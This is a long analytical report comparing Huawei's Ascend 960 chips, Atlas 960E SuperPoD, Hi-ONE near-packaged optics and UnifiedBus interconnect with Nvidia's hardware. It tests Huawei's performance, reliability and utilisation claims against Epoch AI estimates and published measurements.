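Epoch AI concluded before the September event that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It matches each Ascend chip to an Nvidia chip with roughly the same peak performance and counts the years between them. The 950DT has similar memory bandwidth to the H100 of 2022 and half its FP8 speed, which Epoch AI treats as a lag of four years. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the FP4 speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier, in late 2024.

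Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead in FP4 speed to grow from about 7 times to roughly 17.5 times by 2027. The first figure is the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2 PFLOPS, or 6.75, and the second matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the same 2. The 2027 projection therefore depends on the 950 still being Huawei's best chip, which would have been true for most of that year on the old schedule.

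The 960DT will cut Rubin's speed advantage at FP4 from 17.5 times to 8.75 times. Under the old plan, this would have happened in the fourth quarter of 2027. It could now happen in the first quarter, or slightly later for customers who wait for a complete SuperPoD. 李 reports that the air-cooled SuperPoD will go on sale in the second quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the third, while the journalist 董 puts both one quarter later. The 17.5 ratio therefore applies between the arrival of Rubin and that of the 960DT, but no longer to most of 2027. Nvidia's lead still grows from one generation to the next, from 6.75 times to 8.75 times, because Rubin is 2.6 times as fast as the B300 at FP4 and Huawei only doubles its speed.

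The 960PR would narrow Rubin's FP4 lead to a factor of about 4.4, which is smaller than the B300's current lead over the 950. It would reach 8 PFLOPS more than a year before the 970, the chip that Epoch AI expected to bring Huawei near the B200. The table applies Epoch AI's method to the new dates and assumes that "ready" means shipping.

| Measure | Huawei chip | Nvidia level it reaches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
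| FP8 speed | 960DT, Q1 2027 | H100, 2022 | More than four years |
| FP4 speed | 960PR, Q3 2027 | Close to B200, late 2024 | Just under three years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, Q1 2027 | Above Blackwell, late 2024 | Just over two years |

For training, where FP8 and 16-bit speed matter most, Epoch AI's estimate holds up and may even slightly understate Huawei's lag. Huawei will not match the H100's FP8 speed until the 960DT arrives. For decode and four-bit prefill, the lag now looks shorter than three years, if Huawei delivers what it announced. If the 960DT reaches customers only with the first SuperPoDs, the lag in its two rows grows by one quarter using 李's date for those machines, or by two quarters using 董's.

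The bandwidth figure depends on memory that Huawei's suppliers have not yet delivered in quantity, and the FP4 figure depends on a chip with half its specifications missing. Neither figure changes Epoch AI's wider conclusion about total computing power, which depends more on how many chips Huawei can make.

The comparison for 2028 is less certain because Rubin Ultra's specifications are not final. Epoch AI expects it to have one to two times Rubin's FP4 speed, with a central estimate of 38 PFLOPS. That would make it 4.75 times as fast as the Ascend 970, which has 8 PFLOPS, or almost nine times as fast at the top of Epoch AI's range. Feynman could widen the gap further that year.

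### What peak figures miss

Critics disagree about which company these comparisons favour. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is probably wider than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's more mature software lets its chips spend more time doing useful work. Shan and Patel, who have tested the hardware, describe Huawei's software as already mature. Their view makes it less likely that software widens the gap much, at least for developers such as DeepSeek that write their own low-level code for Huawei's chips.

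Software can matter more than a generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Nvidia's GB300 system, which pairs B300 chips with Nvidia's own processors. On the same hardware, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second, one software package produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228. That difference of almost five times is larger than the step from the B300 to Rubin, so a claim to have matched the GB300 is hard to interpret without knowing which software the GB300 was running.

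In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model generates tokens as fast per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT. M4 moves its KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the limits of the chip's HBM.

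The result is good evidence that a well-designed model can run efficiently on the 950DT, but much weaker evidence that the two chips are equally fast, because they ran different models. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so a model that reads half as much data per token would make up the difference. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too. A fair test would run the same model on both chips, in the same number format and at the same speed per user, with each company's best software.

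Most of these comparisons also omit power consumption, although electricity limits many data centres. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. Few comparable figures are available for Huawei's chips. The Atlas 350 card draws up to 600 watts, and the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew 203 watts with no program running. Huawei's September figures for the 960DT, as 李 reports them, omit its power draw, so a buyer cannot yet work out how many chips a given site could run.

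## The Atlas 960 SuperPoDs and their optical links

The Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which Wang launched in September 2026, holds up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. That many chips fill dozens of cabinets, most of them too far apart for copper cables, so Huawei has to send much of the traffic between them as light.

### SuperPoDs, servers, racks and clusters

A server is one computer in one case, often with eight AI chips. A rack, or cabinet, is the frame that holds servers, whether or not they are connected. According to 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, a group of connected servers is a SuperPoD if they all share one scheme of memory addresses.

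A SuperPoD differs from a cluster because its chips share memory addresses. A chip in a SuperPoD can read memory in a distant cabinet much as it reads its own, only more slowly. In a cluster, software must pack data into messages, send them over a network and unpack them at the other end. Huawei builds clusters by joining many SuperPoDs through another network, and its figures of 512,000 and a million chips refer to clusters. By the same definition, Nvidia's 72-chip rack is a SuperPoD that fits in one cabinet.

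Xu explained in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 is a service Huawei Cloud built on the Atlas 900 A3, the SuperPoD with 384 of the older 910C chips. Customers can buy this hardware, which has about 49 terabytes of memory, as an Atlas or rent time on it as CloudMatrix. The same month, Huawei (2025) announced that CloudMatrix would grow from 384 chips to 8,192. When the cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service a year later, the clusters had 1,024 chips.

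### Why reports give two sizes for the Atlas 960

| Machine | Chips | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, 2025 plan | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB | Due Q4 2026, no known example |
| Atlas 950, shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | 2 EFLOPS | 256 TB (see below) | Large-scale supply due around the turn of the year |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB | Not confirmed since |
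| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 1 PB | Due Q3 2027 |

*All figures are Huawei's.*

The speeds in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the speed of one chip. The 15,488 chips in the 2025 plan give 31 EFLOPS at FP8 and 62 at FP4, which Huawei rounded down to 30 and 60. With half as many chips, the Atlas 960E matches the speed of the Atlas 950 planned in 2025, but it is only about a quarter as fast as the Atlas 960 planned that year.

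On launch day, Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reported a machine with 15,488 chips, 220 racks and a floor area of about 2,200 square metres. Xu gave the same figures in his 2025 keynote, dividing the racks into 176 for computing and 44 for communications. But in Huawei's announcement (2026), the machine on stage has 4,096 chips.

The two machines have easily confused names. Huawei's English text calls the new one the Atlas 960E, but the Chinese version, reproduced in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026), gives the same specifications and calls it only the "Ascend 960 SuperPoD". A search for that name will also turn up the larger machine from the year before.

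The Atlas 960E is probably a new design rather than a partly filled version of the old one. The 2025 plan put 88 chips in each computing cabinet, and 4,096 chips would not fill a whole number of those cabinets. Huawei may have kept the planned Atlas 950's layout of 64 chips per cabinet, since 4,096 is a multiple of 64.

It is less clear whether Huawei still plans the larger machine, with 15,488 chips. 李, reporting from the conference for the technology site Zhidongxi, gives 4,096 as the maximum size of an Ascend 960 SuperPoD. *华为发布业内首个基于NPO的超节点昇腾960超节点，明年三季度上市* (李, 2026), from the business outlet Yicai, calls it the largest in the industry at present. Neither description allows for the larger machine in the same generation.

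The best evidence on the other side is a new performance figure. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) mentions 15,488-chip Atlas clusters in its headline and adds that they scale to 120 EFLOPS, up from 60 in the 2025 plan. If Huawei filled the larger machine with 960PRs, at 8 PFLOPS each in FP4, it would reach 124 EFLOPS, or 120 with Huawei's usual rounding. Somebody has therefore updated the larger design for the faster chip, but it could have been Huawei or a journalist doing the calculation. A machine filled with 960PRs would be built for prefill, not training.

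Huawei does not appear to have publicly confirmed or cancelled the 15,488-chip version since 2025. Until it gives a new date, buyers can plan only for the 4,096-chip version.

### The Atlas 950 shrank too

In March 2026, Huawei was still advertising the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 and TaiShan 950 SuperPoD at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026). Xu had planned for the system to fill 160 cabinets and cover 1,000 square metres. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* that it would first be shown publicly in July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. The machine on show had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the planned maximum.

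By September, 1,024 chips had become the normal size for the previous generation. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a launch report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the 960's 4,096 chips as an increase from a previous maximum of 1,024. If the previous maximum had been 8,192, the 960 would have halved it. The wording suggests that Huawei no longer presents the 8,192-chip version as a current product, though the design may still allow "up to 8,192" chips. The 1,024-chip machine would fill 16 of the planned cabinets, so Huawei could in principle extend it.

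Huawei has not explained the smaller size, but a smaller machine has clear advantages. At $20,000 per chip, Epoch AI's assumption for the 950DT, the chips alone would cost about $164 million for the full machine and $20 million for the smaller one, which far more customers can afford. The smaller machine also needs less floor space and fewer long links, and it lets Huawei spread a limited supply of chips over more buyers.

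The July machine's 256 terabytes of memory exceed the HBM on its 1,024 chips, which totals only 147 terabytes at 144 gigabytes each. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026) describes the figure as unified memory addressing. It may include ordinary memory attached to the machine's general-purpose processors. It is also exactly the amount that a 48-bit address can cover, so it may be the most memory the machine can address rather than the amount Huawei installs.

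### When the 960 machines go on sale

Huawei plans air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions of the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but reports differ on when they will go on sale. Zhidongxi's 李 gives the second quarter of 2027 for the air-cooled version and the third quarter for the liquid-cooled one. 董 gives dates a quarter later for both, taken from another newspaper, China Fund News. *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026), published on the morning of the speech, has the same dates as 李, and Yicai also gives the third quarter for the liquid-cooled version.

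The earlier dates are almost certainly right. Three reports of the speech support them where the reports overlap, and the only conflicting account is second-hand. Complete machines with the 960 should therefore reach the market in the second or third quarter of 2027, instead of the fourth quarter as in the old plan.

Huawei describes the Atlas 960E as fully liquid-cooled, so it is the version due in the third quarter. The air-cooled version, due in the second quarter, must use the 960DT, because the 960PR will not be ready by then. The published figure of 4,096 chips is for the liquid-cooled design, and the reports do not give a size for the air-cooled one.

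### How near-packaged optics work

Chips represent ones and zeros as voltages. Faster signals are harder to send through copper because the metal absorbs more of them per metre. Xu said in 2025 that copper cables could connect two cabinets at most. Glass fibre loses very little of the signal over such distances, and Huawei puts the range of its optical links at more than 200 metres. But every optical link needs equipment at each end to convert electricity into light and back.

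In most data centres, this equipment is a plug-in module about the size of a finger. It sits in the front panel of a switch or server, where a technician can easily replace it. The electrical signal weakens and distorts as it crosses the circuit board from the chip to the panel, so a digital signal processor in the module reconstructs the original bits and sends out a clean copy. A modulator then encodes the bits by varying the brightness of a steady laser beam. At the far end, a detector turns the light back into current, and another processor cleans up the signal.

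That processing takes power and time. ServerNews' *Huawei разработала модуль NPO с пропускной способностью до 7,2 Тбит/с* (2026), citing The Register, says that the long electrical path and the signal processor both add delay, and that power use and heat rise as links reach 800 gigabits per second or more.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) shorten the electrical path by placing the optical equipment on the board, a few centimetres from the chip. Over that distance, the signal stays clean enough for the chip's own output to drive the modulator directly, without a signal processor. According to Huawei (2026), this cuts power by about 66% and delay by 90%. The delay figure can only apply to the conversion equipment, because light still takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through each metre of fibre, or 250 nanoseconds each way through a 50-metre cable.

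Some companies go further and put the optics in the same package as the chip, which is called co-packaged optics. This shortens the electrical path even more, but a faulty optical part may require replacing the expensive chip too. With NPO, the optical engine remains a separate component that a manufacturer can test and replace on its own. Huawei also argues that NPO lets customers keep more of their existing suppliers and working habits. In May 2026, the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry standards group, began work on a larger NPO module that Huawei had proposed with a Chinese government research institute and other companies.

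Huawei calls its engine Hi-ONE. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* lists 36 channels of 200 gigabits per second, for a total of 7.2 terabits per second, slightly more than the 6.4 terabits per second of a co-packaged engine from the American company Broadcom. Huawei's press release for Hi-ONE mistakenly gives the speed as 7.2 TB/s (terabytes per second), which would be eight times as fast, but the SuperPoD announcement uses the correct unit.

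The engine is also distinctive for its built-in laser. Lasers age faster when hot, so designers of optics that sit next to a powerful chip often put the laser in a separate unit in a cooler place and bring the light in by fibre. Building the laser in removes the need for those fibres and connectors, but the laser then has to survive near a hot chip, and if it fails, a technician has to replace the engine. Huawei says its design balances these demands, but it has not published lifetime data.

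### Do 5,500 engines replace 48,000 modules?

According to Huawei, an Atlas 960E uses 5,500 Hi-ONE engines where a conventional design would need 48,000 modules of 800 gigabits per second, saving more than 550 kilowatts. The total capacities are similar, at 39.6 petabits per second for the engines and 38.4 for the modules. Each engine has the capacity of nine modules, so 5,333 engines would have been enough, and the rest may be spares or rounding. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 is the better figure because 40,000 would carry only 32 petabits per second.

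The power claim is also plausible. Dividing 550 kilowatts among 48,000 modules gives about 11.5 watts each. If that is 66% of a module's power draw, each module draws a little over 17 watts, which is on the high side of normal for this type. The remaining third, about 280 kilowatts, is roughly 50 watts per Hi-ONE engine.

These engines can carry only part of the machine's traffic. The link bandwidth in the 2025 plan works out to 2.2 terabytes per second per chip. If that counts both directions, as is usual, each chip can send 8.8 terabits per second. The engines provide 9.7 terabits per chip, but a fibre needs an engine at both ends, so they can support only about 4.8 terabits of optical links per chip, or 55% of its bandwidth. The rest presumably runs over copper, which fits Huawei's description of a design that uses copper for short links and optics for long ones.

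The comparison with 48,000 modules makes the power saving look larger than a comparison with a rival product would. Plug-in modules without a signal processor and co-packaged engines already exist, and either would have used less power than Huawei's baseline. The saving applies only to a customer who would otherwise have built the same machine with ordinary modules.

It's also too early to tell how well Huawei can mass-produce the engine. Huawei says that Hi-ONE is the first NPO product in mass production, but Telecompaper describes the 7.2-terabit module as a planned product and expects Huawei to extend live use of an earlier 3.2-terabit generation later in 2026. One Atlas 960E needs 5,500 engines, so a hundred systems would need 550,000.

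### Power and cooling

Huawei has not published the total power draw of an Atlas 960E, so the value of saving 550 kilowatts, or 134 watts per chip, is hard to judge. If a 960DT drew 1,200 watts, twice as much as the Atlas 350 card, the chips would need 4.9 megawatts, and the new optics would cut the combined power of chips and links by roughly a tenth. That would be useful, but it would not remove the extra power needed to run many slower chips.

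The largest version needs liquid cooling because, under the same assumption, 64 chips in a cabinet would alone give off 77 kilowatts of heat. Fans can usually handle a few tens of kilowatts per cabinet. Liquid carries heat away much more effectively, but the building needs pipes, pumps and equipment to cool the liquid again, which many existing data centres lack. An air-cooled machine can go into those buildings if the operator spreads the chips over more cabinets, but this makes the links between chips longer, and more of the links have to be optical.

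### Failures and the 99.8% figure

Large machines fail often because they have many parts. If 1% of optical modules failed each year, a machine with 48,000 of them would lose one about every 18 hours. At the same rate, a machine with 5,500 engines would lose about one a week. But each failure would affect nine times as much traffic, and an engine with 36 channels and its own lasers may well fail more often than a simple module.

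Huawei reports a tenfold improvement in reliability for Hi-ONE and a doubling of the time the whole SuperPoD runs without a fault. These figures are consistent if optics caused about 56% of all faults in the conventional design, since cutting those faults to a tenth would halve the total. Further improvements to the optics would then help little, because most of the remaining faults would come from chips, memory, power supplies and software.

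Xu said in 2025 that Huawei's links also detect a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another path, which makes the fault invisible to the software running on the machine. This protects against a brief interruption or a single failed link, but not against a chip failing during a training run. After a chip failure, the operator usually has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

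Huawei says this gives the system an availability of 99.8%. Availability is the share of time in which a system is usable, so the Atlas 960E would be down for about 17.5 hours a year. That could mean 35 stoppages of half an hour or 210 of five minutes. More frequent stoppages are worse for training, because each one can also lose the work done since the last save. If repair times have not changed, doubling the fault-free time implies that the conventional design would have had an availability of about 99.6%.

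Availability of 99.8% is good for one machine. A cluster of about 100,000 chips would need 25 machines, and if they failed independently, all 25 would be working only 95% of the time. For a million chips, or 244 machines, the figure drops to 61%. Operators deal with this by keeping spare machines and saving their work often, both of which reduce the computing power they get for their money. Huawei's 99.8% figure must come from modelling or tests of early hardware, since no customer will have an Atlas 960E before the third quarter of 2027.

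### Nvidia's racks and its move to optics

In 2025, Xu compared the planned Atlas 950 with Nvidia's NVL144, a rack of Rubin chips due in the second half of 2026. Xu said the Atlas 950 would have nearly 57 times as many chips, but that figure treats each of the rack's 144 dies as a chip. The rack has 72 chips with two dies each, so the ratio is nearly 114 to one when Nvidia's chips are counted the way Huawei counts its own.

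| | Atlas 950 as shown | Atlas 960E | Nvidia Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 4,096 | 72 |
| FP4 speed | 2 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 2.5 EFLOPS |
| HBM | 147 TB | 1 PB | 21 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 PB/s | Up to 39 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 2 TB/s | About 2.2 TB/s | About 3.6 TB/s |

*Totals are the number of chips multiplied by the figures for one chip, except for the Atlas 960E's speed and HBM, which are Huawei's. The last row for Nvidia follows from Xu's comparison, and for the Atlas 960E from the 2025 plan.*

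Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 rack, which was true of the planned 8,192-chip version. That ratio implies about 1.2 EFLOPS at FP8 for the NVL144. The 1,024-chip version Huawei showed in July has 1 EFLOPS, so it is slower. The headline of *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) nevertheless describes it as several times faster than the NVL144. The 1,024-chip version does have about 2.6 times the NVL144's memory bandwidth, which makes it stronger in decode.

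The Atlas 960E should again give Huawei a clear lead per machine. It has about 6.5 times the FP4 speed of a Rubin rack and 25 times the memory bandwidth. But customers can join several Rubin racks in a cluster, so the larger SuperPoD helps mainly when a job needs fast links among more than 72 chips at once, as training very large models often does.

Nvidia has had less need for optics inside its machines. Its 72 chips sit in one rack, close enough to connect with copper, which uses less power than optical links and rarely fails. The co-packaged optics that Nvidia announced in March 2025 were for the switches that connect racks to each other. When Nvidia wants to join chips in several racks into a single machine, it will have to cover the same distances as Huawei and will need optical links there too. It can wait longer than Huawei because each of its chips performs as well as several of Huawei's.

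## How UnifiedBus links the chips, and whether they work as one computer

When thousands of chips train one model, they spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Wang said in his keynote that communication takes more than 40% of the training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of ordinary servers, DoNews reported. Huawei aims to reduce this wait with UnifiedBus, the protocol that links the chips in its SuperPoDs, and a wider design called Peerium, which Xu says lets a million processors work as one computer.

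### Why the chips wait

Developers divide a large model among many chips, usually in several ways at once, and each way produces a different kind of traffic. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the traffic from training a Huawei model with 2 trillion weights.

| Way of dividing the work | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of one large multiplication | 52.9% |
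| Sequence parallelism | Parts of one long text | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens on their way to specialised parts of the model | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | Weight adjustments from separate copies of the model | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results passed from one group of layers to the next | 0.1% |

In tensor parallelism, chips combine their partial results many times in every layer, usually in groups of 8 to 64 neighbours. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups synchronise their copies once per training step, which produces little traffic but sends it the furthest.

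Chips can spend a lot of time on transfers that carry little data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix384, Huawei's machine with 384 of the older 910C chips. Before the team tuned the system, communication took 52.2% of the chips' running time. Pipeline transfers alone took 19.2%, although they account for almost none of the traffic in Huawei's analysis. Chips spent much of that time waiting for an earlier group of layers to finish, and a faster link would not shorten that wait.

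### One protocol instead of several

Most data centres use two kinds of connection, according to 01.me's *a story of unified bus* (2025). Inside each server, a bus such as Nvidia's NVLink lets a few devices share memory at very high speed. Between servers, a network such as InfiniBand can connect tens of thousands of machines, but it needs more software and has longer delays. Data that leaves a server has to switch from the bus protocol to the network protocol.

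UnifiedBus uses the same protocol for the inner and outer networks. Liao told journalists in September that changing from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least microseconds, according to China Economic Net's summary of the meeting. With UnifiedBus, he said, a packet passes from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds. Liao (2025) had set the same delay per hop as a goal in *UB-mesh*, a conference talk.

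At the same meeting, Xu said an Nvidia chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside its 72-chip rack but 200 gigabytes per second outside it, while UnifiedBus provides up to 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets. Epoch AI confirms the ninefold drop but counts one direction only, giving 900 gigabytes per second inside the rack and 100 outside. Xu's Nvidia figures count both directions, but he did not say whether the UnifiedBus figure does. Huawei's advantage between cabinets is therefore fourfold if that figure counts both directions and eightfold if it counts only one.

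Huawei's claims about delay are less consistent. *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters*, a press release published by Baldock (2026), says UnifiedBus cuts a round trip from 7 microseconds to 2. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026) claims a cut from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, a factor of roughly 500.

Measurements on CloudMatrix384 support the more modest claim. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *UBEP* that a chip needs 218 nanoseconds to reach memory attached to its own second die, 929 to reach another chip through one layer of switches, and 2,500 through two. Even an access within one chip takes twice as long as 100 nanoseconds, so a trip across this machine cannot be that fast. The 950's links may be faster, but Huawei would need to publish measurements to show that they are 25 times faster.

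### What Peerium adds

Xu describes Peerium as a combination of shared memory addresses, peer-to-peer links and nested parallel steps. The shared addresses let a chip read memory in another cabinet directly. This helps most when chips exchange many small pieces of data, because preparing a message for each one could take longer than sending it.

In a conventional server, the general-purpose processor (CPU) starts most data transfers and the AI chips wait for its instructions, so the CPU can become a bottleneck as more chips are added. UnifiedBus lets processors, memory, storage and network cards all start transfers themselves.

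*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept users' KV caches in a shared pool of memory that every AI chip could read directly. The system could therefore send a user's second question to any free chip instead of the one that had handled the first.

The nested steps extend bulk synchronous parallel (BSP), a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990. In each step, every processor works on its own data, then the processors exchange results, and all of them wait at a barrier until the exchange is complete. The step therefore takes as long as the slowest processor's calculation, plus the time for the exchange and the barrier. In a group of 100,000 chips, one slow or distant chip delays all the others.

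Liao proposes running such steps inside larger steps. A few neighbouring chips would complete many quick steps with their own barriers, their cabinet would synchronise less often, and the whole cluster would synchronise only rarely. He acknowledges that AI developers already arrange training this way by hand, but in his design the hardware and programming tools would represent these layers directly, so developers could move a task between layers without rewriting it.

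Barriers can slow work down even within one machine. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei, found that a single barrier could take about 15% of the execution time when chips exchange tokens on CloudMatrix384. They removed the global barriers and used a separate arrival signal for each piece of data. This cut the delay of the exchange by up to 52.4% and the time to generate each token by up to 11.1%. On a network this fast, the synchronised steps central to Peerium can become the bottleneck, at least for small and frequent exchanges.

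### How much bandwidth two chips can count on

A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they send to. Nvidia's 72-chip rack is non-blocking, and each packet passes through exactly one switch. APNIC's *scale up fabrics* (2025) describes this layout as typical for links between AI chips. CloudMatrix384 is also non-blocking, according to Epoch AI, at 400 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction. Zuo and colleagues report that traffic between its servers loses less than 3% of its bandwidth.

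A non-blocking network for thousands of chips needs many switches, so Huawei's larger design, UB-Mesh, uses layers. Each cabinet holds 64 chips on eight boards. Each chip has a direct link to the seven others on its board and to one chip on each of the other seven boards. Sixteen cabinets, also joined by direct links, form a pod of 1,024 chips, and a layer of large switches joins eight pods into a machine with 8,192 chips. The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July has 1,024 chips, the same as one pod, so it may not need the top layer.

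The 950's advertised bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second is 1 terabyte per second in each direction. Epoch AI points out that this is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Because the network is layered, traffic to a distant chip then has to share narrower links with other traffic, so the chip can't count on the full rate.

The UB-Mesh paper describes chips with 72 lanes each, of which 16 lead out of the cabinet by default. If the 950 has the same proportions and every chip in a cabinet sends data to other cabinets at once, each can send about 220 gigabytes per second. Inside the cabinet, each chip has at most 56 lanes left for its 14 direct neighbours, or about 56 gigabytes per second to each. A chip can send data to one neighbour faster by routing some of it through others, but only while those have spare lanes. In Nvidia's rack, any two chips can exchange 900 gigabytes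 per second in each direction.

Xu's figure of 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets implies that Huawei now assigns more lanes to those links than the paper did, but outsiders cannot work out how many. Epoch AI objects that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine or between any two chips, so nobody can judge how well the larger SuperPoDs will perform. Liao gives a "full interconnect" of 400 terabits per second for more than 8,000 nodes but does not define it. Split equally, that is only 6 gigabytes per second per node, so the figure must measure something else or have the wrong unit.

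Huawei's own simulations suggest that a layered network slows training only slightly. For a machine of 8,192 chips, Liao and colleagues found that using direct links inside the cabinets instead of a fully switched network reduced throughput by less than 7%. The complete design would need 98% fewer large switches and deliver about twice the performance for its cost. These results apply to a network made mostly of copper cables. The Atlas 960E has far more optical capacity than that layout requires, so its network is probably different.

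The same simulations weaken Xu's argument that slow links between cabinets rule out a million-chip computer. Doubling the links' bandwidth from 8 lanes per chip to 16 raised training throughput by only 0.44% for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Going from 16 to 32 lanes added 1.85% for longer texts. On a 950, 8 lanes would provide about 110 gigabytes per second, close to what an Nvidia chip has outside its rack. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia's chips are faster and need more data to run at full speed.

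### From one SuperPoD to a million chips

Huawei joins SuperPoDs into clusters through an additional network with two layers of switches. 李 reports that the basic version connects 32,000 Ascend 960 chips, or eight SuperPoDs of 4,096 chips each. A version with several parallel networks, called planes, connects up to 512,000. Wang said there are four planes and that another layout, with multiple rails, could connect a million chips.

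Huawei's round numbers for the first two sizes match the limits of a non-blocking network with two layers of switches, although the reports of the speeches do not give the number of ports per switch. If every switch has the same number of ports, such a network can connect half the square of that number, so switches with 256 ports would connect up to 32,768 chips. If Huawei splits each port into four slower ones, a switch has 1,024 ports and the limit rises to 524,288 chips. Each chip then connects to all four planes at a quarter of the original speed, which keeps its total bandwidth the same.

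In a multi-rail layout, chips in the same position in each SuperPoD usually share a separate network, called a rail. Data going to a chip on another rail first crosses the SuperPoD's internal network. This layout allows a larger cluster but makes connection speed depend more on where the chips are.

None of these Atlas 960 clusters can exist yet, because the Ascend 960 chip is not ready. The largest cluster Huawei has spoken of is based on the Atlas 950. Xu said in September that a cluster of 256,000 chips was "being deployed and tested", according to LiveNews.co.nz. Liao said its size suits both the memory needs of upcoming Chinese models and the power supply of a single data-centre campus. Huawei has not said where the cluster is or how many of its chips are running.

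It was probably far from complete. If all its chips were 950DTs, it would need 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 950DT clusters that Huawei has publicly opened so far have around 1,000 chips each. Evidence about performance at larger sizes comes from simulation. Liao and colleagues found that chips in a cluster of about 64,000 kept more than 95% of the throughput they had in a much smaller one. This result measures how much throughput per chip is lost as a cluster grows, not how much of their capacity the chips were using in the smaller cluster.

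### Is it one computer?

Huawei has not always defined "one computer" the same way. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* reports that Xu described a SuperPoD as one logical machine, made of many physical ones, that can learn, think and reason as one. Wang's 2026 definition, which is easier to test, requires the separate parts to share one set of memory addresses. A stricter definition would also require that a programmer can ignore where the data is.

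CloudMatrix384 meets Wang's definition but not the stricter one. Its chips can read each other's memory directly, but the most distant memory takes 11.5 times as long to reach as memory attached to a chip's other die. Liu and colleagues found that when software ignored these distances, some chips finished late and delayed the rest. Many ordinary servers with two processors have the same problem on a smaller scale, and people still call them one computer. It is reasonable to call a SuperPoD one computer too, as long as buyers understand that its software has to account for distance.

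The phrase is much harder to defend for a cluster. In its press release, Huawei promises shared memory addresses "within SuperPoDs", but not across the network between them. By Wang's own definition, a million-chip cluster is therefore many computers that use one protocol. Liao nevertheless calls the 256,000-chip system one machine, while Xu calls it a cluster. Liao's paper also advises programmers to keep a job inside a single SuperPoD if they cannot divide it into smaller copies of itself, which implies that the boundary between SuperPoDs still matters.

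### Do the utilisation claims add up?

Model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak computing capacity used for the calculations a model needs. 李 reports that Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's telecom and computing business, said in September that UnifiedBus raises MFU from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1.75-fold gain. Wang cited a simulation by a Huawei laboratory in which a cluster of 4,096-chip SuperPoDs achieved a 2.75-fold gain over one built from eight-chip servers. A gain that large would raise an MFU of 20% to 55%.

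If communication takes 40% of training time, eliminating it would make training at most 1.67 times as fast and raise MFU from 20% to 33%. Reaching 35% by eliminating communication would require it to take 43% of the time to begin with, and a 2.75-fold gain would require 64%. Halving a 40% share, a more realistic goal, would raise MFU only to 25%.

Both claims therefore depend on other savings, such as less idle time between pipeline stages or quicker recovery from faults. The comparison with eight-chip servers also favors Huawei, because tensor parallelism often needs more than eight chips, and some of the heaviest traffic then has to cross the slow outer network between servers. A 72-chip Nvidia rack also avoids most of this problem, but Huawei did not compare its SuperPoDs with one.

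The two claims may differ because of a wording mistake. A speaker could easily say "1.75 times higher", which means 2.75 times the old result, when the new result is only 1.75 times the old one. The two speakers may also have been describing different tests.

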